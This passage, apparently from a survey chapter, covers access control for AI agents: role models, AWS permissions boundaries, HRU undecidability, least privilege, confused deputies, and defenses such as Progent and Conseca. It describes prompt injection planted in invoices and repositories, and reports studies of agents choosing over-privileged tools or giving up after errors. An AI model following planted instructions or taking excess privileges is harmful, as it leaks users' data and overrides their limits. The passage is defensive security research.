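
Under a general rule, a viewer of a folder is also a viewer of the files in it. To decide whether the assistant may open invoice 7, Zanzibar looks up the file's parent folder and finds the assistant among its viewers. Rules can combine groups by union, intersection or exclusion. At the time of the paper, the system held more than two trillion such records and answered 95 percent of checks within 10 milliseconds.

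Copies of the permission records sit in data centers around the world, so a check may use an old copy. Suppose Ana removes the assistant from the folder and then asks a colleague to put the payroll there. A server that hasn't yet received the removal would let the assistant read the payroll. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. They solve it by storing a timestamp with each new version of a file's contents and checking access to that version only against permission records at least as recent as the timestamp.

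Even with up-to-date records, inherited permissions are only appropriate if people put things in the right folder. If the colleague adds the payroll to the folder while the assistant is still a viewer, the assistant gains access to it, though nobody decided to grant that access.

Under all of these models, the system decides on a request when someone makes it. Usage control extends the decision over the whole period of use. Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* combines ordinary authorizations with obligations, which the user has to fulfill, and conditions, such as the time of day. The system can withdraw access partway through, and using a resource can change the attributes that the next decision depends on, as in The Open Group's cash machine example. A usage rule could allow Ana's assistant one email per task, and stop it at the fourth invoice if she cancels. Wei and Xiong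 regard usage control as the closest ancestor of what agents need, but think it did not cover requesters that choose their own operations or effects in other people's systems.

### Does a role suit an agent?

Roles save work because jobs change slowly. Sandhu cites a NIST study of 28 organizations, which indicated that a role's permissions change less often than its membership. The pattern is reversed for an AI assistant, which stays the same while its job changes hourly.

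Suppose Ana's assistant summarizes invoices at nine, arranges a meeting at ten and pays a supplier at eleven. A single "assistant" role has to cover all three tasks, so the assistant can make payments at nine, while it is reading a stranger's invoice. Separate roles could limit each task to the permissions it needs, but an administrator would have to foresee the tasks, and ten permissions can be combined into 1,023 different roles. Administrators of ordinary systems have the same problem, which they call role explosion.

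Sessions partly solve this problem, because the assistant could belong to all three roles but have only one active at a time. But in RBAC0, users choose which of their roles to activate. If the assistant counts as the user, an attacker can plant an instruction in an invoice that directs it to activate the payments role first. To prevent this, the harness would have to choose the role based on Ana's request, before the model reads any invoices.

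This still would not stop the theft of the folder, because a role for handling invoices would probably include permission to send mail to any recipient. Blocking attachments after the assistant has read outside text would help, but that rule depends on the order of events, and Sandhu put control over sequences of operations outside the direct scope of RBAC.

A role is better suited to setting the outer limit on what an agent may ever do, since that part of its policy changes slowly. An "invoice assistant" role, for example, might never allow access to payroll or payments, whatever anyone asks of the agent. The narrower limit for each task then has to be set outside the role.

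### When several parties have a say

At least four parties can have a claim to decide what an agent may do. The user chooses the task. An employer is responsible for what happens on its systems. The owner of each resource controls access to it, and the provider of a tool decides which operations it offers. Ana can ask her assistant to consult the accountant's ledger, but she can't grant the assistant access because the ledger isn't hers.

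A cautious way to combine their rules is to permit only the actions that all of them allow. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, does this with permissions boundaries. An administrator attaches a boundary to a user, who can then do only what both the boundary and an ordinary grant allow. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of Shirley, whose boundary covers storage, monitoring and virtual servers. Her only grant lets her create new users, which the boundary doesn't cover, so she can do nothing.

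The same calculation applies to Ana's assistant. Ana has two roles in it, as the user with a task and as the head of a business with standing rules. She also wants the assistant to compare the invoices with the accountant's ledger.

- User: {read folder, mail accountant, read ledger}
- Employer: {read folder, write folder, mail accountant, mail others, read ledger}
- Resource owners: {read folder, write folder, mail accountant, mail others}
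- Tool providers: {read folder, mail accountant, mail others, read ledger}

The intersection is {read folder, mail accountant}. The assistant cannot read the ledger because the accountant, who owns it, has not agreed. Only Ana's grant for this task, which names a recipient, prevents it from mailing the stranger. If she had allowed "send mail" without naming a recipient, "mail others" would be in all four sets and the assistant could mail the stranger.

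The tool provider has more influence than its position in the list suggests. If the mail service recognizes only "send mail", neither Ana nor her business can grant anything narrower through it, so they have to enforce any tighter restriction at a gateway or in the harness.

AWS itself does not use intersection throughout. A resource can carry its own policy that grants access to a named user. For an ordinary user in the same account, such a grant takes effect even if the boundary omits the operation. An explicit denial still prevails. Leaving out organization-wide limits, the user's permissions are

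((I ∩ B) ∪ R) \ D,

where I is what the user's own policies grant, B is the boundary, R is what resources grant to the user directly, and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies.

AWS illustrates each outcome with an employee called Nikhil. His boundary denies all use of a storage area for logs, so he can't write there even if the storage area's own policy allows it. The boundary doesn't mention the service that stores passwords and keys, so he can read one of those secrets if the secret's own policy allows it. An administrator therefore can't rely on the boundary alone to limit everything Nikhil can access. For an agent, anything it must not access needs an explicit denial or a limit that no resource owner can override. AWS provides such limits through organization-wide policies, which restrict every request from an account's users.

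Intersection also assumes that everyone is judging the same thing. Booth and colleagues raise the case of an agent that gathers data from several sources. A user may have permission to see each source, but it is unclear who decides whether she may see the combined answer, which can be more sensitive than any of its parts. Each owner has agreed only to let her read their own source, and none of them controls the combined answer.

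Each additional party can also block a task, and the user may not know which one did. The quickest fix is to loosen every party's limits until the agent works, but the intersection of those limits then excludes very little.

### Can a right reach the wrong person?

So far the sets have been fixed, but real policies contain rules for changing them, such as an owner's right to admit new readers. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, posed the safety question: given an access matrix and the commands that may alter it, can a particular right ever appear in a cell where it was not before? If it can, the starting matrix is unsafe for that right.

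In their model a command first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of simple steps, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a principal or a resource. One of their commands lets an owner share a file:

```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
```

Another, CREATE, makes a file and enters "own" for its creator. Now add a command, not in the paper, for an agent that recruits helpers:

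```
command SPAWN_read(agent, helper, file)
  if read in (agent, file)
  then create subject helper
       enter read into (helper, file)
```

Ana's folder might go through this sequence:

1. CREATE(Ana, folder) gives Ana "own".
2. CONFER_read(Ana, assistant, folder) gives the assistant "read".
3. SPAWN_read(assistant, helper, folder) creates a helper that also has "read".

Suppose Ana stops after the second command and asks whether "read" on the folder can spread further. It can, because she can share it again herself. Harrison and colleagues therefore remove from the matrix anyone the questioner trusts not to pass on the right, and then ask again. With Ana removed and only CREATE and CONFER available, the folder is safe, because nobody owns it and so nobody can add a reader. With SPAWN_read available, it is unsafe, as the third command shows.

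The verdict covers permission but not authority. If the assistant emails all twelve invoices to the stranger, no new "read" appears in the folder's column, so a folder that is safe in this sense can still have its contents leaked.

### Why no general test exists

A three-command example is easy to check by hand, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. Their proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules.

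Each cell of the tape becomes a principal. The first principal owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which records the order of the cells. If a cell contains the symbol X, its principal has a right called X over itself. If the machine is in state q and reading that cell, the principal also has a right called q over itself. All of these rights are ordinary entries in an access matrix.

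Each rule of the machine becomes a command. For the rule "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and enter state p", the command checks that the current principal's cell contains q and X, deletes them, adds Y there, and adds p to the cell of the principal on the left. When the machine moves past the used part of the tape, a command creates a new principal. At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix simulates the machine exactly.

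The right that stands for the machine's final state then appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. Computer scientists had long known that no algorithm can predict whether every machine will do so, so no algorithm can settle safety for every access-control system. Writing a separate test for each system doesn't help either, because Harrison and colleagues showed that no complete test exists even for one fixed set of commands that imitates a machine able to run any program.

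This does not make any particular system hopeless, just as an engineer can often show that a given program stops. Several restricted kinds of system do have a test:

- **One step per command.** If each command performs a single step, none can create something and grant rights over it at once. New principals are then interchangeable, which limits how long the shortest leak can be. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in a proof about how hard this case is, and corrected it. Hardly any real system qualifies. Even creating a file takes two steps, since the creator also becomes its owner.
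- **No creation.** With a fixed set of principals and resources, the number of possible matrices is finite, so a program can search them all. The search may take impractically long.
- **Take-grant systems.** These allow creation but offer only a few fixed ways of moving rights. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to its size.

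Even if a system can only add rights and never delete them, no general procedure can decide whether a right could leak to someone who shouldn't have it, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University.

In a take-grant system, a principal with "take" over another can copy any right the other holds. A principal with "grant" over another can give the other any of its own rights. Principals can also create new principals and give up rights. If all principals cooperate, a right can reach a principal exactly when a chain of take and grant links connects that principal to one that already has the right. A program can therefore check whether a principal could gain a right by searching for such a chain.

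Rights can flow in either direction along the links, because a principal can create new principals. Suppose the assistant can read the folder and has "take" over a helper. By itself, this link lets rights flow only from the helper to the assistant. To get "read" on the folder, the helper creates a new principal, over which it has both "take" and "grant". The assistant takes the "grant" right from the helper and uses it to give the new principal "read" on the folder. The helper then takes "read" from the new principal.

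### Agents that create principals

Many agents can start sub-agents, register accounts or issue access keys, so commands like SPAWN_read now exist in real products. The general proof means that a designer who lets agents create principals under arbitrary rules may have no way to tell whether the product is safe, though it does not show that any of these products is unsafe. A sensible designer would therefore keep the rules simple enough to analyze.

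Agents also change which subjects the questioner can leave out of the test. Ana could remove herself and an ordinary program from the matrix, but not an assistant that reads strangers' invoices. The trick with the newcomer works only if the assistant takes part, and an instruction planted in an invoice might cause it to.

An example in the AWS documentation shows how an administrator can let someone else create users and still limit those users' permissions, even if that person makes mistakes. María, the administrator, wants Zhang to create user accounts without being able to create an all-powerful one. She writes a boundary that caps what new users can do, and she lets Zhang create a user only if he attaches it. He can't edit or remove the boundary. When Zhang first tries to set up Nikhil's account, he forgets the boundary, and AWS refuses the request. On his second attempt he attaches it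 but also grants Nikhil full control over user accounts. Because of the boundary, Nikhil can change his own password but can't create another user.

But the ceiling for new users includes storage, which Zhang cannot use. He can create a user who has access to the storage, and María's policy also lets him reset users' passwords. AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting Zhang with the storage. If Ana's harness gave every helper the same standard ceiling, her assistant could gain permissions the same way, by creating a helper with more access than the assistant has and telling that helper what to do. A helper's ceiling has to stay within the permissions of the agent that creates it.

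## Least privilege: how much access a task needs

A ceiling such as the one María wrote for Zhang's new users sets the most that a principal may ever do. Under the stricter principle of least privilege, a principal should hold only the permissions its current job needs.

### The job in the definition

A set of permissions is sufficient for a job if a principal can do the job with it. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any permission makes the job impossible. To send Ana's summary, the assistant has to read twelve invoices and email one address. Permission to delete invoices is excess, because the assistant can do the job without it.

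A job can have more than one minimal set of permissions. Suppose the accountant wants only the total for the quarter, and the assistant can get it from either the invoice folder or Ana's bookkeeping program. Permission to read either one is enough, but neither permission includes the other, so there is no single least set.

Need-to-know is a narrower rule than least privilege. In military work, it means that someone with the right clearance may read a secret only if their duties require it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this rule as an example of least privilege, which also covers writing, deleting, paying and sending. The assistant needs to know what the invoices say, but it may not need to send attachments.

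A sandbox is a mechanism that confines a program, while least privilege is a standard for how tight the confinement should be. If a program needs only one file, a sandbox that lets it read its user's entire home folder falls short of that standard, even if it works as designed.

The definition of least privilege assumes that somebody knows the job before setting the permissions. That is reasonable for a payroll program, because its code contains every operation it can perform.

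### Fixed programs with too much access

Developers often request more access than an app needs, even when its task is fixed. Felt, Chin and colleagues measured this for Android apps in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011). Each app came with a list of requested permissions, which the user accepted when installing the app. The researchers built a tool, Stowaway, that identified the system functions an app's compiled code called, looked up the permission each function required, and compared the results with the app's list. They determined which permissions the functions required by running automated tests on Android itself.

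They applied Stowaway to 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions they did not use. They also found signs that developers were trying to request only what they needed, but that poor documentation misled them. The one-third figure may be too high. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) notes that Stowaway could not handle reflection, in which a program chooses functions by name as it runs. A permission that an app used only through reflection could look unnecessary.

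Later figures are worse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that automate software projects), in which 99.8 percent had more access than they needed.

Agents inherit these broad grants. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older kind of access token. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but the token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

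Some services can't grant access as narrow as a task needs. Many use OAuth, a standard for letting an application act on a user's account, which divides access into scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that permits transfers but can't specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. A proposed extension can include these details, but each call then needs its own grant.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which an agent's access can be too broad. For Ana's assistant, they are:

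- the tools it can see, which needn't include payments
- whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen
- the arguments, such as the email's recipient
- how much of a tool's output reaches the model, which may not need suppliers' bank details
- what the assistant passes on to a sub-agent

### Two plans for one summary

Stowaway could work out an app's needs from its code, but an agent has no such code to inspect. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* says that companies usually respond by giving an agent every tool its role might need, whatever the task.

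Granting an agent only the access it plans to use would be an improvement, but Zhou and Zhang show that this can still be too much. For example, Ana's assistant could add up the invoices itself (the local plan) or upload them to a service that extracts the figures (the hosted plan).

If the assistant proposes the hosted plan, a system might grant exactly the permissions that plan needs. Those permissions are the minimum for the plan, which fails without permission to upload. But Ana's task doesn't need the upload, because the local plan produces the same summary.

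Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. Let Π_q(g) be the plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions already granted. The agent should look for a plan π in Π_q(g) such that

A(π) ⊆ G.

If Ana has granted only "read the folder" and "mail the accountant", the local plan qualifies but the hosted one does not.

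Suppose some invoices are poor scans and the assistant misreads them. The local plan no longer meets the quality threshold, so no plan is left within the grant. The system could ask Ana to allow the upload, or offer her a summary without the illegible invoices. It could also propose getting the figures from her bookkeeping program, which would show the assistant more of her business but disclose nothing to another company. Whether the upload or the bookkeeping program is better depends on the policy, so Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting the tradeoff.

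The assistant has to open the invoices to find out whether they are legible. Zhou and Zhang propose authorizing limited exploration first and any further access separately. Ana's harness could let the assistant read the folder before it can send data out. But by the time it asks for more access, it will have read the stranger's invoice, so the request needs an independent check.

### Writing a policy from the task: Conseca

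Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each task:

1. Conseca gives a language model the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date and the user's name.
2. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable, and why.
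3. The agent starts work, and ordinary software checks every call against the policy.
4. If the software refuses a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. The prototype gives up after repeated failures, up to ten.

Given a request to answer urgent work email, the model wrote a policy that let the agent send messages only from the user's account, to addresses at her company, and with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy also barred the agent from deleting email.

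For Ana, the model might write a policy that permits reading the folder and mailing the accountant. It would do this before anyone opened the seventh invoice, so the invoice's small print could not affect the policy. The file's name might affect it, because the prototype treats file names as trusted. If Ana's colleagues kept the name the stranger gave the file, that name could contain an instruction. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge a similar risk with email addresses, which are also long enough to contain an instruction.

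Conseca relies on the user, the developer who chooses the trusted context, and the model that writes the policy. A developer can have the user approve the policy before work begins, but the prototype cannot widen it later. If Ana asked her assistant to do whatever her accountant's latest email requested, the model would have to write the policy without knowing what the email said. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave user overrides to future work.

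### Revising the policy: Progent

In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a policy is a list of rules about an agent's tools and their arguments, such as "allow send_email when the recipient is the accountant". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. It can change the policy as the agent learns more.

A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the result might require a change to the policy. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

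A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of all calls that the current policy P allows, the solver checks whether the proposed policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If the updated policy P′ allows no new calls, the change is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. If P′ allows at least one new call, Progent treats the change as an expansion and holds it for approval, even if the change also removes some permissions.

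Suppose Ana's first policy allows mail to anyone at her accountant's firm. The assistant looks up the accountant's address, and Progent narrows the rule to that address without asking her. Then the assistant reads the seventh invoice, and the planted text leads the policy-writing model to add the stranger's address. The text has no effect on the solver's comparison of the new policy, P′, with the current one, P. The solver finds a call that P′ allows and P does not, so the change has to wait for Ana's approval.

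The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or an automatic approval or refusal. Progent therefore depends on the user's original request, the model's first policy, and the approver. The solver can check whether a change adds permissions, but not whether the task needs them.

### Fitting permissions to a plan: MiniScope

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue that handwritten policies require expertise and that language models can't provide rigorous guarantees. Their system instead calculates permissions from the agent's proposed plan.

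MiniScope orders OAuth scopes by which ones include others. For example, a scope for managing files includes the scope for reading them. It then uses an integer program, an optimization that either chooses or leaves out each scope, to find the set with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. The user approves this set. If the plan changes and needs a scope outside the set, the user has to grant that scope too.

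This moves much of the trust to whoever defines the scopes and their costs. If a job can be done with access to either the invoice folder or the bookkeeping program, the costs determine which one MiniScope chooses. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best set is unique. MiniScope also starts from a plan, so if the assistant proposes uploading Ana's invoices, MiniScope will look for the smallest set of scopes that includes the upload.

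### Results on AgentDojo and other tests

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used benchmark for defenses against prompt injection. It simulates agents that handle banking, workplace chat, travel bookings, and office work such as email and calendars. Each attack places an instruction in the data a tool returns. Researchers measure how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it completes the attacker's.

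On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues used Progent to reduce the attack success rate from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, while the agent completed about as many user tasks as before. They got this result even though they automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The first policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before the agent read any planted text.

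With manual approval the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious user who would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so the user would have few to review. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

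In their AgentDojo tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steered the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs. They also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the result is better evidence for limiting what agents do than for limiting what they read.

Shi and colleagues then tried three attacks designed to defeat Progent. One told the policy-writing model to allow every tool, another asked it to permit the calls the attacker needed, and a third used software that searches for effective injections. The attack success rate rose only slightly, even with automatic approval. The results are encouraging, but Progent's own designers chose the attacks.

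The evidence for Conseca is thinner. Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote 20 tasks involving files and email, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| No changes to files or mail | 0.0 |

Conseca's security was tested with a planted email that told the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except one that told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This shows that the policy can depend on the task, but one planted email doesn't give an attack success rate to compare with Progent's. MiniScope is designed to limit the permissions an agent is granted, which an attack success rate doesn't measure directly.

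*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented.

### Can a model write its own limits?

Conseca and Progent let a language model write the rules that are supposed to contain the damage from the stranger's instruction. This seems circular if a language model can't be relied on to ignore that instruction.

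The answer depends on what the model has read. When it writes the first policy, it has read Ana's request and the list of tools, but none of the invoices. The same separation protects ceLLMate's choice of rules. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), also has a model predict the access a task needs before any repository text or tool output is available. The host software checks the prediction and makes it the maximum access for the whole task, including any sub-agents.

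This order prevents the stranger from influencing the first policy, but the policy can still be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Conseca for implicitly assuming that its policy generator is safe. If the model mistakenly allows mail to any address, the software will enforce that rule and let the folder go to the stranger.

People can limit such mistakes by writing some of the rules themselves. In Progent, an organization can forbid certain calls for every task, and no policy written by a model can override the ban. A user can also read the first policy before the agent starts, which is far easier than predicting everything the agent might do.

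The objection is stronger when a policy has to change because of something the agent has read. A manager might email a request that legitimately requires a new permission, and a stranger might email asking for the same one. Progent requires someone or something to approve the change, but a model that approved its own proposals would provide no independent check. The low rate of successful attacks under automatic approval suggests that the policy-writing model usually resisted those attacks, but does not guarantee that it will resist others.

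### Choosing among permitted tools

Even a good policy may let an agent choose between a narrow tool and a powerful one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which kind agents choose. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including health care, databases and government. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database, which bypasses the usual checks.

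The standard tools initially return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones. Of the 11 models they tested, 6 did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

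Errors had a large effect on tool choice. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it did so after trying one standard tool, and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It reduced over-privileged choices from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one model and increased them from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in another. Training for least privilege worked better, reducing over-privileged choices to 27.0 percent in Qwen3-8B.

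In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Seven of the models had been in the original study, where four had over-privileged selection rates above 30 percent. Only two did in the new runs. DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 31.8 to 18.6 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9 to 12.9 percent. Llama's lower rate doesn't indicate caution, because after an error the model often called a tool that didn't exist. Over-privileged tool selection does occur, but how often depends heavily on the model and the test conditions.

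A low rate of over-privileged choices can also mean that an agent gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such choices in 1.5 percent of the new runs, but it completed 19.9 percent of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, although a second call to any of those tools would have succeeded.

### Elastic least privilege

Agents might choose better if they could see how much access each option required. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a system that charges agents for extra permissions from a budget that refills over time. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan expires automatically, and the agent can save money by returning a permission early.

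The price per minute is

s × Σ h·w,

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight w could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, and equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of that combination already present.

One such combination is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out. An agent with one of the three uses 1.5 times the basic amount of its budget, and an agent with two uses 3 times. The system does not grant the third, regardless of budget. It also records what the agent has read, so returning a permission doesn't reset the count.

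Ana's task needs all three. The invoices contain strangers' text and sensitive figures, and the summary has to go out by email. The system would stop the theft but also block the message to the accountant, unless Ana approved an exception or a trusted component prepared a safe summary for a separate session.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa illustrate the scheme with a simulation, using numbers they chose to make its behavior visible. An agent under attack borrows access to one private repository after another until its budget runs out, by which time it has had access to eight, for between 11 and 18 minutes each. The budget limits how much access the agent holds and for how long, but an agent can leak a file in seconds. The agent can't publish the code because the scheme forbids the combination of permissions it would need.

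The proposal also assumes that agents will respond to the prices they see. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested part of this by adding a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description, without enforcing anything. For the largest Qwen model they tested, the share of over-privileged choices fell from 38.4 to 19.1 percent. Labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce the rate for any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

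But the labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The same Qwen model still used one at some point in 73.0 percent of scenarios, compared with 77.2 percent without labels. When the researchers combined the labels with an instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools, that figure fell to 39.3 percent, and the share of tasks the model completed using only standard tools rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

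In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools once before using the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool and published the article.

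## Capabilities and the confused deputy

A program can hold only the permissions its job needs and still use one of them for the wrong person. The risk arises when a program works for several parties and nothing ties each request to the party it serves. The standard example is a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

### How a compiler destroyed the billing records

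*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident, with minor details changed. Tymshare kept its compiler, which turned customers' source code into runnable programs, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in (SYSX)STAT. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL.

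The compiler's permissions came from two sources. The customer who ran it lent it permission to use the customer's own files. Tymshare had given it a "home files license" to write to any file in SYSX, so that it could update the statistics. The records disappeared in four steps:

1. A customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing.
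3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. The license covered all of SYSX, so the check passed.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file. The compiler did, but only because Tymshare wanted it to keep statistics. The operating system looked for any permission that covered the file, and the compiler had no way to specify that this request should use only the customer's permissions. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

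Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, called the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. For example, when a Unix program asks to open a file by name, it presents no particular permission, and the request either succeeds or fails. The paper compares this to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter.

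Hardy considered several repairs. The compiler could have rejected suspicious file names, but its programmers wrote the output code before SYSX existed, and some people had good reason to send output there. A list of forbidden files would also have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Limiting the compiler's license to the statistics file would have followed the principle of least privilege and protected the billing records, but a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics.

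Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing between its own license and the customer's permissions. If the compiler used the customer's permissions to open the debugging file, the request for (SYSX)BILL would fail. This fixed the compiler, but other programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions, some of which had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

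### Passing a capability instead of a name

Hardy's preferred solution was to replace the file names given to the compiler with capabilities, which combine name and permission. The idea was already a decade old. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965; published in a journal in 1966) had described a system designed around it. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Levy's history of these systems, a program could create a subordinate program, grant it a capability with chosen rights, and later delete that capability. It could also look up a capability by its text name in a directory, or pass one to a protected procedure that it called.

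With these operations, the compiler would work as follows:

1. When Tymshare installs the compiler, it gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file.
2. The customer's own command program looks up the debugging file in the customer's directories and passes the resulting capability to the compiler.
3. The compiler writes statistics using Tymshare's capability and debugging output using the customer's.

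A customer who wants to overwrite (SYSX)BILL fails at step 2, because none of her directories contains a capability for writing to it. Typing the name doesn't help, since the compiler no longer opens files by name. In the lecture slides *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2025) reworks the example with a modern compiler and gets the same result.

Miller (2009) stated the general rule as two conditions. The requester must have every permission that a request uses, and must have chosen to include it in the request. Tymshare's system met the first condition but not the second.

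Hardy reported that KeyKOS, an operating system built entirely on capabilities, had directories and other familiar features, all reached through capabilities. He also said that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access control lists, because capabilities replaced many special mechanisms. He worked for the company that sold KeyKOS, so this is a vendor's account.

Later researchers applied the idea inside programming languages. In the language E, each reference from one object to another is a capability, and an object can send a message to another only if it holds a reference to it. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) uses this approach to let separately written programs cooperate without damaging each other's work. The dissertation treats access control together with concurrency control, which prevents activities that run at the same time from interfering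 with one another.

### Why the two kinds of list are not equivalent

Access control lists and capability lists record the same access matrix at any one moment, but Miller and colleagues argue that the matrix leaves out how programs make requests and how its entries change.

With an access control list, a program needs a name for the resource as well as separate permission to use it, while a capability combines the two. Access control lists must also name the principals that receive permissions, so administrators usually list people or user accounts rather than each running program. A capability system can give every running copy of a program its own permissions. Anyone who can change a resource's access control list can normally change the whole list, while the holder of a capability manages only its own.

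Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that access control and capabilities differ in a small model programming language. Their access control system allowed everything their capability system allowed, and more. For example, the access control system let a program store a reference to a file it had no permission to write, and stopped the program only when it tried to use the reference. The capability system prevented the program from obtaining the reference at all.

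Capabilities and access control lists differ less sharply in practice. A participant in *Do capabilities work?*, a mailing-list discussion, accused Miller and colleagues of choosing examples that favor capabilities, and recalled that VMS, an older operating system, could combine a file's access control list with one attached to the running program. Designers can therefore make access control lists distinguish between programs, even if few do.

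### Close's argument against access control lists

Close (2009), in *ACLs Don't*, went further and argued that access control lists cannot make correct decisions once more than two principals are involved. His argument has five steps:

1. A service with an access control list decides on a request by looking up who sent it.
2. A program that deals with several parties often receives a name from one of them and includes it in a request to another.
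3. The name carries no permission, and the request doesn't show who supplied it.
4. The service therefore receives the same request whether the program chose the name for its own purposes or a hostile party supplied it.
5. The service should allow one of these requests and refuse the other, but it has to treat them alike.

In a message to a web standards mailing list, Close (2009) described an example with a photo site, a printing service and a storage service. The photo site asks the printing service where to put a picture, and the printing service replies with the address of a new file at the storage service. The photo site then asks the storage service to copy the picture there. A dishonest printing service can instead reply with the address of another of the photo site's pictures. The storage service confirms that the photo site may write to that address, and the copy overwrites the second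 picture.

Close's alternative was the web-key, a web address that contains an unguessable secret and works for anyone who has it. The messages would look the same, but the printer could not send a working address for a picture nobody had given it access to.

Ian Hickson replied that the photo site's mistake was to trust an address from a potentially hostile source. Close asked what check it should have made. The site could have compared the address with a list of its own pictures, but Hardy rejected this kind of check, since the list would have to cover everything the site can write to and stay up to date.

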